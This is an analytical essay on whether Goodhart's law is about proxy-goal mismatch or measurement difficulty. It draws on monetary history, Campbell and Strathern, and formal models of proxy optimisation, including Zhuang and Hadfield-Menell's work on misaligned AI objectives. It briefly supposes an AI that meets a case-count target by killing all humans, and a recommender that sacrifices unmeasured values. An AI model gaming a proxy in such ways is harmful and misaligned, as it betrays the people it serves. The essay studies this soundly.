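# Is Goodhart's law about goals or about measurement?

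## Goodhart's law and the two readings

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote an early version in a 1975 article on monetary policy. People now apply it to any numbers that organisations use to guide decisions, such as schools' test scores, hospitals' patient counts, researchers' citations, and the rewards that engineers train AI systems to maximise.

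Few people doubt that such failures happen, but they disagree about what fails. Some blame the gap between the number and the thing it stands for, and a few of them doubt that the number stands for anything definite. Others think the thing is real and clear enough, and blame the measurement. The disagreement matters to anyone who sets a target, because better measurement will help if measurement is the problem, but not if the number would be the wrong target even when recorded perfectly.

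### A class and its test

Suppose a course covers 2,000 facts and the final test asks for 100 of them. A pupil who knows 1,200 facts, or 60 per cent of the course, will get about 60 questions right, give or take five depending on which facts are tested. If the teacher gets hold of the test and spends the last weeks of term on only those 100 questions, the pupil learns the 40 answers she lacked and scores 100. She now knows 1,240 facts, or 62 per cent of the course, so her score has risen by 40 points while her knowledge has risen by two. If the teacher dropped a unit to make time for this, the pupil may know less than she would have otherwise.

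The testing specialist James Popham gave a similar case in *Teaching to the Test?* (ASCD, 2001). A district tests 25 words from a list of 500. If teachers teach the whole list, a pupil who gets 60 per cent of the items right probably knows about 60 per cent of the 500 words. But if a teacher photocopies the 25 items and drills pupils on them, nobody can infer much from their scores about how many of the other 475 words they know.

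Real test results show the same pattern, though less clearly. Reading Rockets, a website on teaching children to read, cites a study of a district that relied heavily on drilling test items. In that district, 83 per cent of students chose the right answer to "87 - 24 =" on a multiple-choice item, but only 66 per cent could answer "Subtract 24 from 87" when they had to supply the number themselves. Drilling probably explains only part of this 17-point gap, since students anywhere can guess at a multiple-choice item.

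The class example illustrates most of the terms used in the dispute. The *goal* is what a person or organisation wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. In this case, the goal is for pupils to know the course. A *proxy* is anything somebody pursues or consults in place of the goal. A *measure* is a quantity somebody records, such as the score. The score becomes a *target* when someone rewards the teacher for raising it or sets up a decision procedure to raise it.

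A proxy need not be a measure. If a teacher wants her pupils to understand the French Revolution but settles for them being able to retell it in the right order, she is pursuing a proxy even if she never gives a mark. Some definitions are narrower. Oliver Braganza, a researcher on proxy measures, told the University of Bonn (2023) in an interview that a proxy measure is an indicator people use because they cannot perfectly assess the underlying goal. This fits test scores well, but applying it to all proxies would assume the measurement reading of Goodhart's law, because it makes difficulty of assessment the reason for having a proxy.

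*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or a procedure push to raise the target. A teacher who glances at last year's paper applies a little, while one whose job depends on the results may apply a great deal. A proxy that is useful under light pressure can be useless under heavy pressure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the failure as the point at which people have used a metric so much to improve a system that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. *Gaming* is raising the target by means that do not serve the goal, and the drilling is mostly gaming.

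A score can also be wrong in two ways. The five points of luck are *noise*, random error that doesn't change the average. The education researcher Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, illustrates this with a vocabulary test for job applicants. Replacing the word "feckless" with the equally hard "parsimonious" raises some applicants' scores and lowers others', but the average over a large group stays the same. *Distortion* is a mismatch between what a score rewards and what it is meant to reward, and it can exist even when the marking is perfect. Once the teacher knows the paper, each of the 100 facts on it is worth a point and each of the other 1,900 is worth nothing, although the school wants pupils to know all of them.

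### The exchange on LessWrong

The school in this example can tell what went wrong because it has something to compare the score with. The Tumblr blogger nostalgebraist asked where that something comes from. Kaj_Sotala (2020) linked to the argument and quoted its first four paragraphs in *nostalgebraist*, an August post on the forum LessWrong, under the heading "Recursive Goodhart's Law".

It is easy to say that Goodhart's law has bad effects, but hard to explain why they are bad to someone who does not already agree. Anyone explaining it must eventually claim that the results are worse by some standard, and nostalgebraist objects that "any such standard, when examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own."

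A worked example meant to show that maximising a function is dangerous still relies on another function, which everyone has agreed not to question. Suppose Alice follows a cautious rule of thumb and wins some money, while Bob computes the best possible action according to his model of the world, acts on it, and wins less. Bob has done worse in dollars, which the example treats as the one true target. If there is no true target, nostalgebraist asks, how can a metric's failure to capture it be the problem?

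Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, starts from nearly the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that nobody can conceive of Goodhart's law without first positing a goal. He concludes that we should posit one, however hard it is to define, because people who decline to do so cannot see the danger. He takes the goal of a competitive system such as academic science to be whatever a society agrees the system should achieve. This definition makes the law usable, but it does not answer nostalgebraist, who could ask whether any such agreement captures what the people who made it wanted.

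In the comments under Kaj_Sotala's post, Brendan Long objected that the argument skips a step. As Long understood the law, it is about how hard it is "to specify a measurable target which exactly matches your true goal", and has nothing to do with whether true goals exist. In Long's example, a donor picks a COVID-19 charity whose measurable aim is to reduce the official number of cases. The charity could spend all its money bribing people not to report cases, or making it harder to get tested. An AI with the same aim could achieve it perfectly by killing all humans.

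Long wrote that none of this shows that every possible goal is open to the same abuse. The donor still wants something well defined, namely fewer actual cases, brought about by a method that passes "a filter defined by my brain", but cannot measure it. Kaj_Sotala, one of several people who replied, suggested that fewer cases was itself a stand-in for a more basic goal, such as preventing deaths.

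### Three claims

Long and nostalgebraist are partly talking past each other, because the exchange runs together three claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

On the *mismatch reading*, Goodhart's law concerns any difference between a proxy and the goal, whatever its cause. The official case count differs from the number of infections, the charity tries to improve the count, and the difference grows. The reading applies whether the donor chose the count because infections are hard to observe, because the count was already on a website, or because nobody thought about it for long.

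In Long's *measurability reading*, the goal is well defined, and the law is about the difficulty of finding a measurable target that matches it. People who hold this view agree that the case count and the goal differ, but they attribute the difference to this difficulty and apply the law only to cases where it is the cause.

The two readings agree about nearly everything in the charity example, so we need a different kind of case to separate them. The philosopher Neth mentions one in passing in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose the value of an outcome is αx + βy, where x and y are two features of the outcome and the weights α and β are how much each feature matters. Somebody who has no idea what the weights are might maximise x + y. Even if that person can measure both features exactly, the proxy is wrong because it trades one feature against the other at the wrong rate. Someone who optimises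 hard for it may give up a lot of what matters more for a little extra of what matters less. A defender of the measurability reading could reply that the weights are one more thing nobody has managed to measure. But that stretches "measurement" to include working out what one wants, which leaves little difference between the two readings except their names.

The *no-true-goal thesis*, the strong form of the mismatch reading, is that whatever anyone names as the true goal is another proxy, and that there may be no final goal behind it. The opening paragraphs of nostalgebraist's post suggest this thesis but end on a question rather than stating it outright. Long read the post as saying that true goals do not exist, and objected mostly to that claim.

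One can consistently accept the mismatch reading and reject the thesis, as the class example shows. If the goal is only that pupils know the 2,000 facts, with no deeper purpose such as wisdom or employment behind it, then the goal is complete, definite and countable. The drilled score still rises by 40 points while knowledge rises by two, and the gap between the 100 questions and the 2,000 facts accounts for the whole difference. Neth's argument is similar. He assumes a true utility function, a formula for how good each state of the world is, which nobody can write down. He then asks when it is harmful to maximise a simpler function that omits some of its features. He can ask this only because he has assumed a true function with features to omit.

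I think the concession nostalgebraist complained about is smaller here than the Alice and Bob story suggests, because comparing two results requires less than naming a final goal. A parent can see that a class which knows 1,240 facts and scores 100 is worse off than one which knows 1,800 and scores 90, without believing that the number of facts known is the ultimate purpose of education. The same parent might be appalled if a school stopped students from sleeping to teach them the last 200 facts. The number of facts known would then have Goodhart problems of its own, as nostalgebraist says, but it would still have ranked the two classes correctly. Neth's mathematics partly supports this. One of the conditions under which he shows that maximising a proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start requires only that states of the world have some order from worse to better, and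 that order can have gaps.

Doubt about the goal causes trouble, but it can arise before there is any proxy. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) lists it separately from three other causes of failure: the difficulty of finding suitable data, imperfect correlation between metric and goal, and perverse incentives. His example is a committee whose members want different and perhaps incompatible things, so there may be no metric that correlates positively with what each of them wants. He adds that the other three causes all presuppose a goal that is understood and coherent, an assumption he attributes to Goodhart and to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who formulated a similar law.

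### The removal test

We can test which of these claims a given failure supports by removing one part of the situation, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the failure remains. We can remove the difficulty of measuring, the mismatch between proxy and goal, or the doubt about the goal.

In the class example, doubt about the goal is the easiest problem to remove, because we can stipulate that the goal is knowledge of the 2,000 facts. The failure remains. It also remains if we remove the errors of measurement, so that every answer is marked correctly, no pupil is ill on the day and no question is ambiguous. Koretz makes the point with a vocabulary test in which somebody stops each applicant on the way in and teaches them the 40 words on the test. The scores become worthless as a guide to vocabulary, even though nothing was wrong with the words.

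The examiner can remove the mismatch by drawing a fresh 100 questions at random each year after teaching has ended. A teacher who drills last year's paper then raises her pupil's expected score by two points, which matches the rise in the pupil's knowledge. Chance in the choice of questions affects scores as much as before, so the measurement is no more precise. But the failure disappears because drilling is no longer worthwhile.

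That result favours the mismatch reading, but measurement also played a part. The examiner asked only 100 questions because asking 2,000 would take too long. If testing took no time, the school could ask about everything, and drilling the paper would be the same as teaching the course. Removing the difficulty of testing would then also remove the mismatch, and we could not tell from the experiment which of the two had mattered. The failure in the class depends directly on the mismatch, and the difficulty of measurement is the reason the mismatch existed. The removal test can separate the readings only if it removes one part without also removing the other.

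Long's charity example partly supports each reading. If the donor could count every infection, reported or not, bribing people to keep quiet or making tests harder to get would not lower the count, so those two failures depend on the difficulty of measuring. But the AI that kills everyone brings the true number of cases to zero along with the official one, so even a perfect count would show complete success. Long's filter on acceptable methods rules this out, but the filter is a part of what the donor wants that no count of infections includes, however accurate.

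## What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

Brendan Long offered the measurability reading as an understanding of Goodhart's law, but two academics other than Goodhart wrote the familiar sentence about measures and targets, in the 1990s. Goodhart's own line, from 1975, mentions neither a measure nor a target. He quotes it in *Goodhart’s law*, his entry for an encyclopedia of central banking: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A statistical regularity is a relationship between two quantities, such as the amount of money in an economy and the level of prices. Goodhart was describing the collapse of this relationship, which can happen even if statisticians record both quantities perfectly.

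### The money supply in the early 1970s

A central bank that wants low inflation cannot set inflation directly. Goodhart writes in the entry that in the early 1970s central banks increasingly adopted targets for the money supply, which they saw as an "intermediate, and potentially manageable, variable". This works only if the demand for money is predictable. *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?* (Goodhart, 2007) expresses this demand as M/P = f(y, R, π) + w, where M is the stock of money, P the price level, y real output, R the interest rate, π the inflation rate and w an error term. If f stays the same and w is small, the bank can infer a good deal about output and prices from the amount of money people hold, and can estimate how far it must raise interest rates to slow the growth of money.

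Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, and the Bank asked him to find out whether British demand for money was predictable in this way. He gave his answer in *The importance of money* (1970), written with Crockett. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the relationship looked quite stable both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broader one that also included interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank preferred £M3, largely because officials could trace its movements to the lending behind them.

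The result mattered to the Bank, which wanted to end the limits the government had placed on the main banks' lending almost continuously since 1939. If people predictably held less money when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could replace the limits. The authorities lifted them in 1971. Over the next two years bank lending and £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, although rates reached 13 per cent in the autumn of 1973. Goodhart's equation had failed within a couple of years after he estimated it. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

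Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the change of system, while critics blamed lax monetary policy. Once banks were free to compete, they offered much higher interest on deposits. Some may have offered so much that a well-placed borrower could profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. This adds to £M3 even though nobody has bought anything. The equation for M1 continued to work well.

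Other countries had similar trouble between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart noticed that the equation for the central bank's preferred aggregate almost always failed worst. Oil prices and a property boom could explain why many relationships weakened, but not why the chosen ones weakened most. In the encyclopedia entry he adds that countries tended to choose whichever aggregate had looked most stable. Its equation would then be likely to fit somewhat worse later by chance alone, because the best of several past fits usually owes something to luck. But chance should have made the chosen aggregate about average, not the worst.

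It is less clear that £M3 was a target when its equation failed. Goodhart writes of "the monetary target" in the entry, but of the central bank's "preferred monetary indicator" in the memoir. The banks that increased £M3 were competing for market share, and he does not suggest that they were trying to move the statistic. The episode therefore involved little or no gaming of the kind that occurs when teachers drill pupils on a test.

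Not every relationship broke. Inflation surged after £M3 did and slowed after £M3 slowed, and most British monetarists, who held that the money supply governs prices, became surer than ever that broad money mattered. In the 2007 lecture, Goodhart accepts that money growth and inflation have moved together in the long run under many different monetary systems, and he thinks central banks went too far when they stopped paying attention to money. If that long-run relationship holds, the law's reference to "any observed statistical regularity" was too strong, at least over long periods.

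### A joke and the Lucas critique

Goodhart never meant the line as a theory. He delivered it at a conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) dates to July 1975, and in his memoir he calls it a "jocular footnote". He told an interviewer for Radix UK's *Big data* that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. He thought *The Times* had little justification for crediting him with undermining monetarism.

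Goodhart has worded the law in more than one way. In the memoir and in *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), the law is that whenever a government relies on an observed regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". This wording limits the law to governments and omits the words "tend to".

In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart compares his line with the Lucas critique, an argument by the American economist Robert Lucas. Economists estimate relationships from data on how people behaved under the policy of the time. If the policy changes, people may behave differently, and the old relationship is then a poor guide to the new policy's effects. The 1970 equation, for example, described deposits when lending controls gave banks less reason to bid for them, but the Bank used it to predict what would happen without the controls.

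Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes Goodhart as saying that past relationships "depended on the particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities", so nobody could count on them if the aim changed. Steele's example is wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might therefore restrict ring sales. Couples would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales would stop predicting births.

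Steele thinks Goodhart's law is more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, because Lucas offered a remedy. An economist can try to model how people decide, work out how they would respond to the new policy, and forecast from that. Goodhart agrees that his law contains the core of the critique, and concedes that he based it only on "some limited empirical observation", while Lucas had an analysis. But he thinks the law is rather more general, because the authorities respond to a target too. Once they have set one, they want to claim success, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

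### A relationship that fails because control works

In both accounts, the breakdown happens because people change their behavior in response to policy. Goodhart's sentence also applies when only the central bank changes its behavior and it achieves its goal.

Suppose that inflation, expressed as a deviation from its average, is π = x + s, where x is an indicator that statisticians record without error and s is an independent shock that nobody can foresee. If x and s each have a variance of 1, inflation has a variance of 2 and its covariance with x is 1. The correlation between inflation and x is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which makes x a useful guide to inflation.

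The central bank now begins to act on x, tightening policy enough to lower inflation by one percentage point whenever x predicts an extra point. Inflation becomes π = x − x + s = s. Since s is independent of x, the correlation between x and inflation is zero.

An observed statistical regularity has collapsed after the bank used it for control purposes, as Goodhart's sentence predicts. But the variance of inflation has halved, from 2 to 1, which is the lowest the bank can achieve because it cannot foresee s. If the bank had offset only half of x, the variance would have been 1.25 and the correlation about 0.45. As the bank offsets more of x, up to the full amount, it controls inflation better and the indicator appears less related to inflation.

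An economist who saw only the later data might tell the bank that x was worthless and advise it to stop reacting to x. If the bank took the advice, the variance would go back to 2 and the correlation to 0.71, because the indicator's effect on inflation never changed and the bank had been cancelling it out.

Neither modern reading describes this case. The statisticians measure everything exactly, and the bank never pursued x in place of its goal, stable inflation. It used x as a guide and came closer to that goal.

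Goodhart wrote about *observed* regularities, and the observed one disappears here, although the causal one survives. One could call the causal one the real regularity, and Lucas's solution depends on it, because an economist who knows how x affects inflation, and how the bank responds to x, can predict the zero correlation in advance. Britain fared much worse, and Goodhart judged in hindsight that policy in 1972 and 1973 had been far too weak. The example shows only that his wording covers successful control as well as failed control.

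### Campbell's two laws

Donald Campbell arrived at his law while writing about how to evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) notes that he had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. He calls his conclusions "pessimistic laws", in the plural, because one is about the number and the other is about the world. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more apt it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes ...". Goodhart's sentence has nothing like this second claim.

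Campbell's police example contains both kinds of corruption. Some American police departments were held accountable for their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could corrupt the number by failing to record a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime, which made the rate look better. They could corrupt both the number and the justice system by bargaining with a burglar they had caught in the act. The more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, the lighter his sentence, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

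Failure to record complaints fits the measurability reading, since an independent record of complaints would expose it, but several of Campbell's other examples do not. In the version of his paper reprinted in a journal as Campbell (2011), he describes Soviet factories whose managers had to meet production goals. A nail factory made its largest nails when the goal was total weight and its smallest when the goal was the number of items. Nails are easy to weigh and count accurately, but the country still got too many of the wrong size.

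The body count in Vietnam is a harder case for the measurability reading, because it began as an improvement in measurement. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large, and nobody could verify them. The American military replaced them with a count of only the bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to judge individual units, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside holding territory, or in place of it. Campbell connects that pressure with the massacre at My Lai. It is unclear how much of the massacre the pressure explains, but soldiers still had a bad goal, even though the new number was easier to verify.

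Campbell also reports an early version of the argument that there is no goal behind the proxy. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and the schools paid the contractors according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test and defended this by saying that the agreed goal *was* a higher score on that test. Campbell writes that most people thought this scandalous. They plainly wanted something that the contract had left out, though their reaction doesn't prove that they could have defined a good education.

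Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he offered his laws "at least for the U.S. scene". Some heavily used figures, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed to him relatively immune, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

Many cases that people now call Goodhart's law look more like Campbell's. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department that must not keep patients waiting longer than six months. At six months, it sends them back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the clock without an operation. In *Notes on Targeting* (2023), the economist Brian Easton gives the example of patients who wait in ambulances, where the hospital does not yet count their waiting time. In both cases, it is more natural to say that somebody corrupted a number, though one could also say that the correlation between recorded and actual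 waiting times collapsed.

### From a relationship to a measure

The modern wording comes from writers on accountability. Keith Hoskin, in a 1996 chapter, stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Hoskin, and Hoskin credited it to Goodhart, but their versions omit Goodhart's reference to a relationship between two quantities and his qualifier "tend to".

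Strathern's example is the upper second, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes between students. If half the students at a university get an upper second or better, learning whether one of them did gives an employer one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no fact can carry. If 95 per cent do, it gives about 0.29 bits on average.

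This could happen in two ways. Examiners might have lowered the standard, making the degree a worse guide to what its holder can do. Or students might have worked harder and learned more while the standard stayed the same. The degree would then reflect each student's achievement as accurately as before, and the university would have done what it set out to do. But employers would still find the degree less useful for choosing between applicants because, as with the central bank's indicator, success would have removed the variation that made the number informative. Whether the upper second is still a "good measure" depends on whether it is meant to certify students or to rank them.

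Strathern's larger subject is closer to Campbell's second law. In her account, university audit examines the provision for teaching more than the education students receive, and it can damage the life of the institution it is supposed to check. Better marking would not fix either problem.

### What the wordings settle

Goodhart's texts support half of the measurability reading. In his account, the central banks' goal was clearly to control inflation. They turned to the money supply because they wanted something they could manage, not because inflation was hard to measure, and his explanation of the breakdown doesn't involve errors in counting deposits. In 2007 he doubted that official figures captured inflation properly, because they might leave out house prices and other asset prices, but he raised this as a further reason to watch money, not as an explanation of what had gone wrong in the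 1970s.

Goodhart himself supported making a measure a target. *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of him, says he testified to a parliamentary committee in New Zealand in favour of a bill that would make the central bank pursue an agreed inflation target. He also urged the committee to tie the governor's salary to hitting it. This would have been bad advice if, as Hoskin wrote, every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

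The mismatch reading fits Goodhart better, though loosely. He complained that the relationship between the money supply and the things that mattered would change once policy relied on it. That is different from a gap between proxy and goal, since a proxy can differ greatly from the goal and still have a dependable relationship with it. Campbell's examples of nails and the body count support the mismatch reading more directly, while his example of unrecorded complaints supports the measurability reading. Hoskin's and Strathern's wording also seems to favour the measurability reading because it places the fault in the measure, but it gives no reason why the measure goes bad. None of these writers argues that there is no goal behind the proxy.

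Settling the question of wording would not decide what people should now mean by the law. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, bases an argument about how to choose targets on the phrase "statistical regularity", and he is right that the phrase lost some of its meaning when it became "measure". But Goodhart's original was a joke based on a handful of monetary statistics, which he did not claim to have explained. Taken literally, the law covers a central bank's success in steadying inflation, while people who invoke it today nearly always mean that something has gone wrong, so they may be naming the problem after the wrong man. Nor can what Goodhart said in Sydney settle whether a better count would get the surgical department's waiting patients their operations, which depends on how the department behaves.

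## The gap between a proxy and a goal

On the mismatch reading, the surgical department's patients go without operations because the department works to improve its waiting-time record, which can improve without anyone operating. The important questions are how the record diverges from the goal once people try to improve it, and whether patients end up worse off than if nobody had tried.

### Four mechanisms

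Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric. In their terms, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal. They describe four ways this can happen.

In the *regressional* mechanism, the metric equals the goal plus something unrelated to it. Anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for a large unrelated part, so a school that gives prizes for the ten best scores rewards luck as well as knowledge. Measurement error is the usual source of the unrelated part, but not the only one. A firm that hires the applicants with the most years of experience will get some who are skilled and some who merely started young, even if it counts the years exactly.

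In the *extremal* mechanism, the relationship between the proxy and the goal holds in ordinary conditions and fails at extremes. Suppose a pupil who does h hours of homework a week gains h − 0.05h² units of learning. If pupils do between one and three hours, hours are a good guide to learning, since three hours bring 2.55 units. But if a school keeps demanding more homework, learning peaks at 5 units at ten hours and falls to zero at twenty. The hours are counted correctly, but the school's rule that more homework brings more learning was too simple, and the error was too small to notice at three hours. Manheim and Garrabrant do give one case that depends on measurement, in which an instrument reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed for.

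The *causal* mechanism begins with the regulator's own intervention. A planner who builds enough windmills on a windy site will slow the wind there, and the old wind records will no longer apply. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without uncertainty or a mistaken understanding, so it doesn't require a measurement problem either. It isn't always harmful, since the central bank that cancelled out its own indicator broke a correlation this way and got steadier inflation.

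The *adversarial* mechanism involves other people with goals of their own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them for the reward. This could have happened even if the authorities had counted every dead snake correctly, so the mechanism doesn't require measurement error. But difficulty of measurement may explain why they chose such an exploitable target, since they might never have paid for dead snakes if they had been able to count the live ones in the wild.

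The LessWrong post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional mechanism does not feel like what the original law described, and that any definition that includes it must be very broad. The arithmetic partly supports this objection.

### A score that is half luck

In *How much do you believe your results* (2023), Eric Neyman imagines an official who runs trials of 2,000 health interventions. The quality of the interventions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each trial's result is the intervention's quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. The trials are unbiased, meaning that if the official repeated one many times, the average result would approach the true quality.

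Suppose an intervention scores 4. Quality and noise have the same distribution and add up to 4, so the expected value of each is 2. The official should therefore expect half the benefit measured in the trial, even though the trial was unbiased.

The expected quality is the score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance, which is the variance of quality plus the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, the multiplier is 1/2. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the variances are 1 and 9, so the multiplier is 1/10 and the expected quality at a score of 10 is 1.

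The goal falls short of the proxy in both cases, but it still rises with the proxy. With equal variances, scores of 2, 4 and 6 predict qualities of 1, 2 and 3, so the intervention with the highest score is still the best choice, and the score is still a good measure for the official's purposes. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe a proxy like this as "inefficient, but it's not doomed", though they show that this conclusion depends on how common extreme errors are.

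The official can still go wrong by mixing the two kinds of trial. If 1,000 trials have a noise of 1 and another 1,000 have a noise of 3, nearly all the top scores will come from the noisier trials. A score of 10 from one of those predicts a quality of 1, while a score of 4 from a quieter trial predicts 2, so an official who ranks by raw score will pick worse interventions. Reducing the noise or discounting each score by the right amount would solve the problem. Both remedies concern measurement, so this failure fits the measurability reading well.

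In the comments, Neyman describes a variation in which the trials measure short-term effects perfectly and long-term effects not at all. If the long-term effects average zero and are independent of the short-term ones, a score of 4 predicts a total quality of 4. The proxy leaves out part of the goal, but the official loses nothing on average by relying on it, except the chance to choose better. This holds when the official is choosing from a fixed list. If the designers of the interventions could trade long-term benefits for short-term ones, they would have a reason to do so, and the long-term effects would no longer average zero.

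### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of trade-off in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness or beauty. A person values all of them but gives a robot an objective to maximise that includes only some. Every feature has a lowest possible value, and every increase in a feature uses part of a limited budget, so eventually the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another.

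Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four, and a budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the site starts at 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. If it maximises only revenue plus engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

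Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, which would explain why designers leave well-being out. But when they tried every pair of features as the proxy, the site always ended up worse than it began, even when the pair was diversity and well-being. A site that measured well-being perfectly, and maximised it together with diversity, would fail in the same way, by sacrificing revenue and engagement.

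They prove that if the optimisation settles in a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose the robot stopped while diversity was still above its minimum. It could lower diversity a little and use the freed budget to increase revenue. This would raise the proxy, which counts revenue but not diversity, so the robot had not yet maximised it. The proof does not depend on why the proxy omits a feature.

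Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth gives a case in which it is ideal. Suppose the true value is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising y leads to x = 0 and y = 5, which has a true value of 10, the highest possible within the limit. The proxy omits x, which has real value, but each unit of x uses as much of the limit as a unit of y and adds only half as much value.

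Proving that maximising a proxy does harm therefore requires a further assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use one that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of value, the states that are feasible and at least that good must form a compact set, meaning here that the set includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is infeasible or worse than the chosen level.

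The condition ignores the features' minimum values, so it fails in the example with x + 2y. The states with x = −10, y = 7 and with x = −100, y = 52 are both feasible and both have a value of 4, and there are more such states with x as low as you like. Compactness does hold, under some further technical conditions, when each feature matters less and less relative to its cost as the feature increases.

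Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage exactly when Compactness holds. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually pushes the true value to or below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

### Neth's objections

Neth bases one of his two objections on the proviso about how far a feature can fall. His example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true value is x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximises happiness alone.

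| State (x, y) | Budget used | Proxy, x | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 20 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The best state within the budget is (3.32, 3.32). Maximising x leads to (4.25, 0), because y still uses 1 unit of the budget at zero and x uses the remaining 19 (2^4.25 is about 19). Moving there from (3, 3) loses 1.75 units of true value, while moving there from (2, 2) gains 0.25.

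Most of the damage comes late in the optimisation. From (2, 2), the optimiser can double x without changing y, which raises the true value to 6. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of x then reduces y by 2. Stopping at (4, 2) would have been much better than going to the corner, but even the corner is better than the starting point.

Compactness holds in this example whichever state a person starts from, so it cannot explain why one person loses and the other gains. The person at (2, 2) gains only because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −1, maximising x would end at about (4.29, −1), with a true value of 3.29, and both people would lose. The theorem describes what would happen if features could fall far enough, but in a given case they may not be able to. Neth concludes that Compactness is too weak to explain actual failures.

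Neth also thinks Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. If no state can have a value below zero, then every affordable state has a value of at least zero. The set of affordable states is unbounded if we ignore the features' minimum values, so Compactness fails. Neth shows that this has little to do with the harm by applying a formula to x + y that keeps every result between 0 and 1 and preserves the order of the states. Someone who starts at (3, 3) and maximises x still ends up worse off, though Compactness no longer holds.

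### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions to explain this kind of harm, which he calls *proxy failure*. He takes the term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), in which John, Caldwell and colleagues consider proxy failure an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals.

*Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Neth's example meets this condition because the best state has as much beauty as happiness. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it cannot lead to the best state. Neth defends the condition by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy represents only some of them, and a fair bargain is unlikely to leave all the others with nothing.

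But someone can miss the best possible state and still end up better off, as the person who started at (2, 2) did. Neth therefore adds a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were.

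The condition holds at (3, 3), where the present value is 6 and the best feasible state without beauty has a value of 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the present value is only 4. Neth's more realistic case is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But maximising publications will eventually damage its research if its papers now have some significance and no number of insignificant papers would be worth as much as its present research.

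Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Given that maximising the proxy drives omitted features to their minimum, the condition that any such state is worse than the present immediately implies harm. The condition is still useful because somebody can investigate, in a particular case, how good things are now compared with the best that is possible without the omitted feature. This comparison can favour the proxy. Drilling pupils for a test would ruin a good school, but it may improve one where pupils learn almost nothing.

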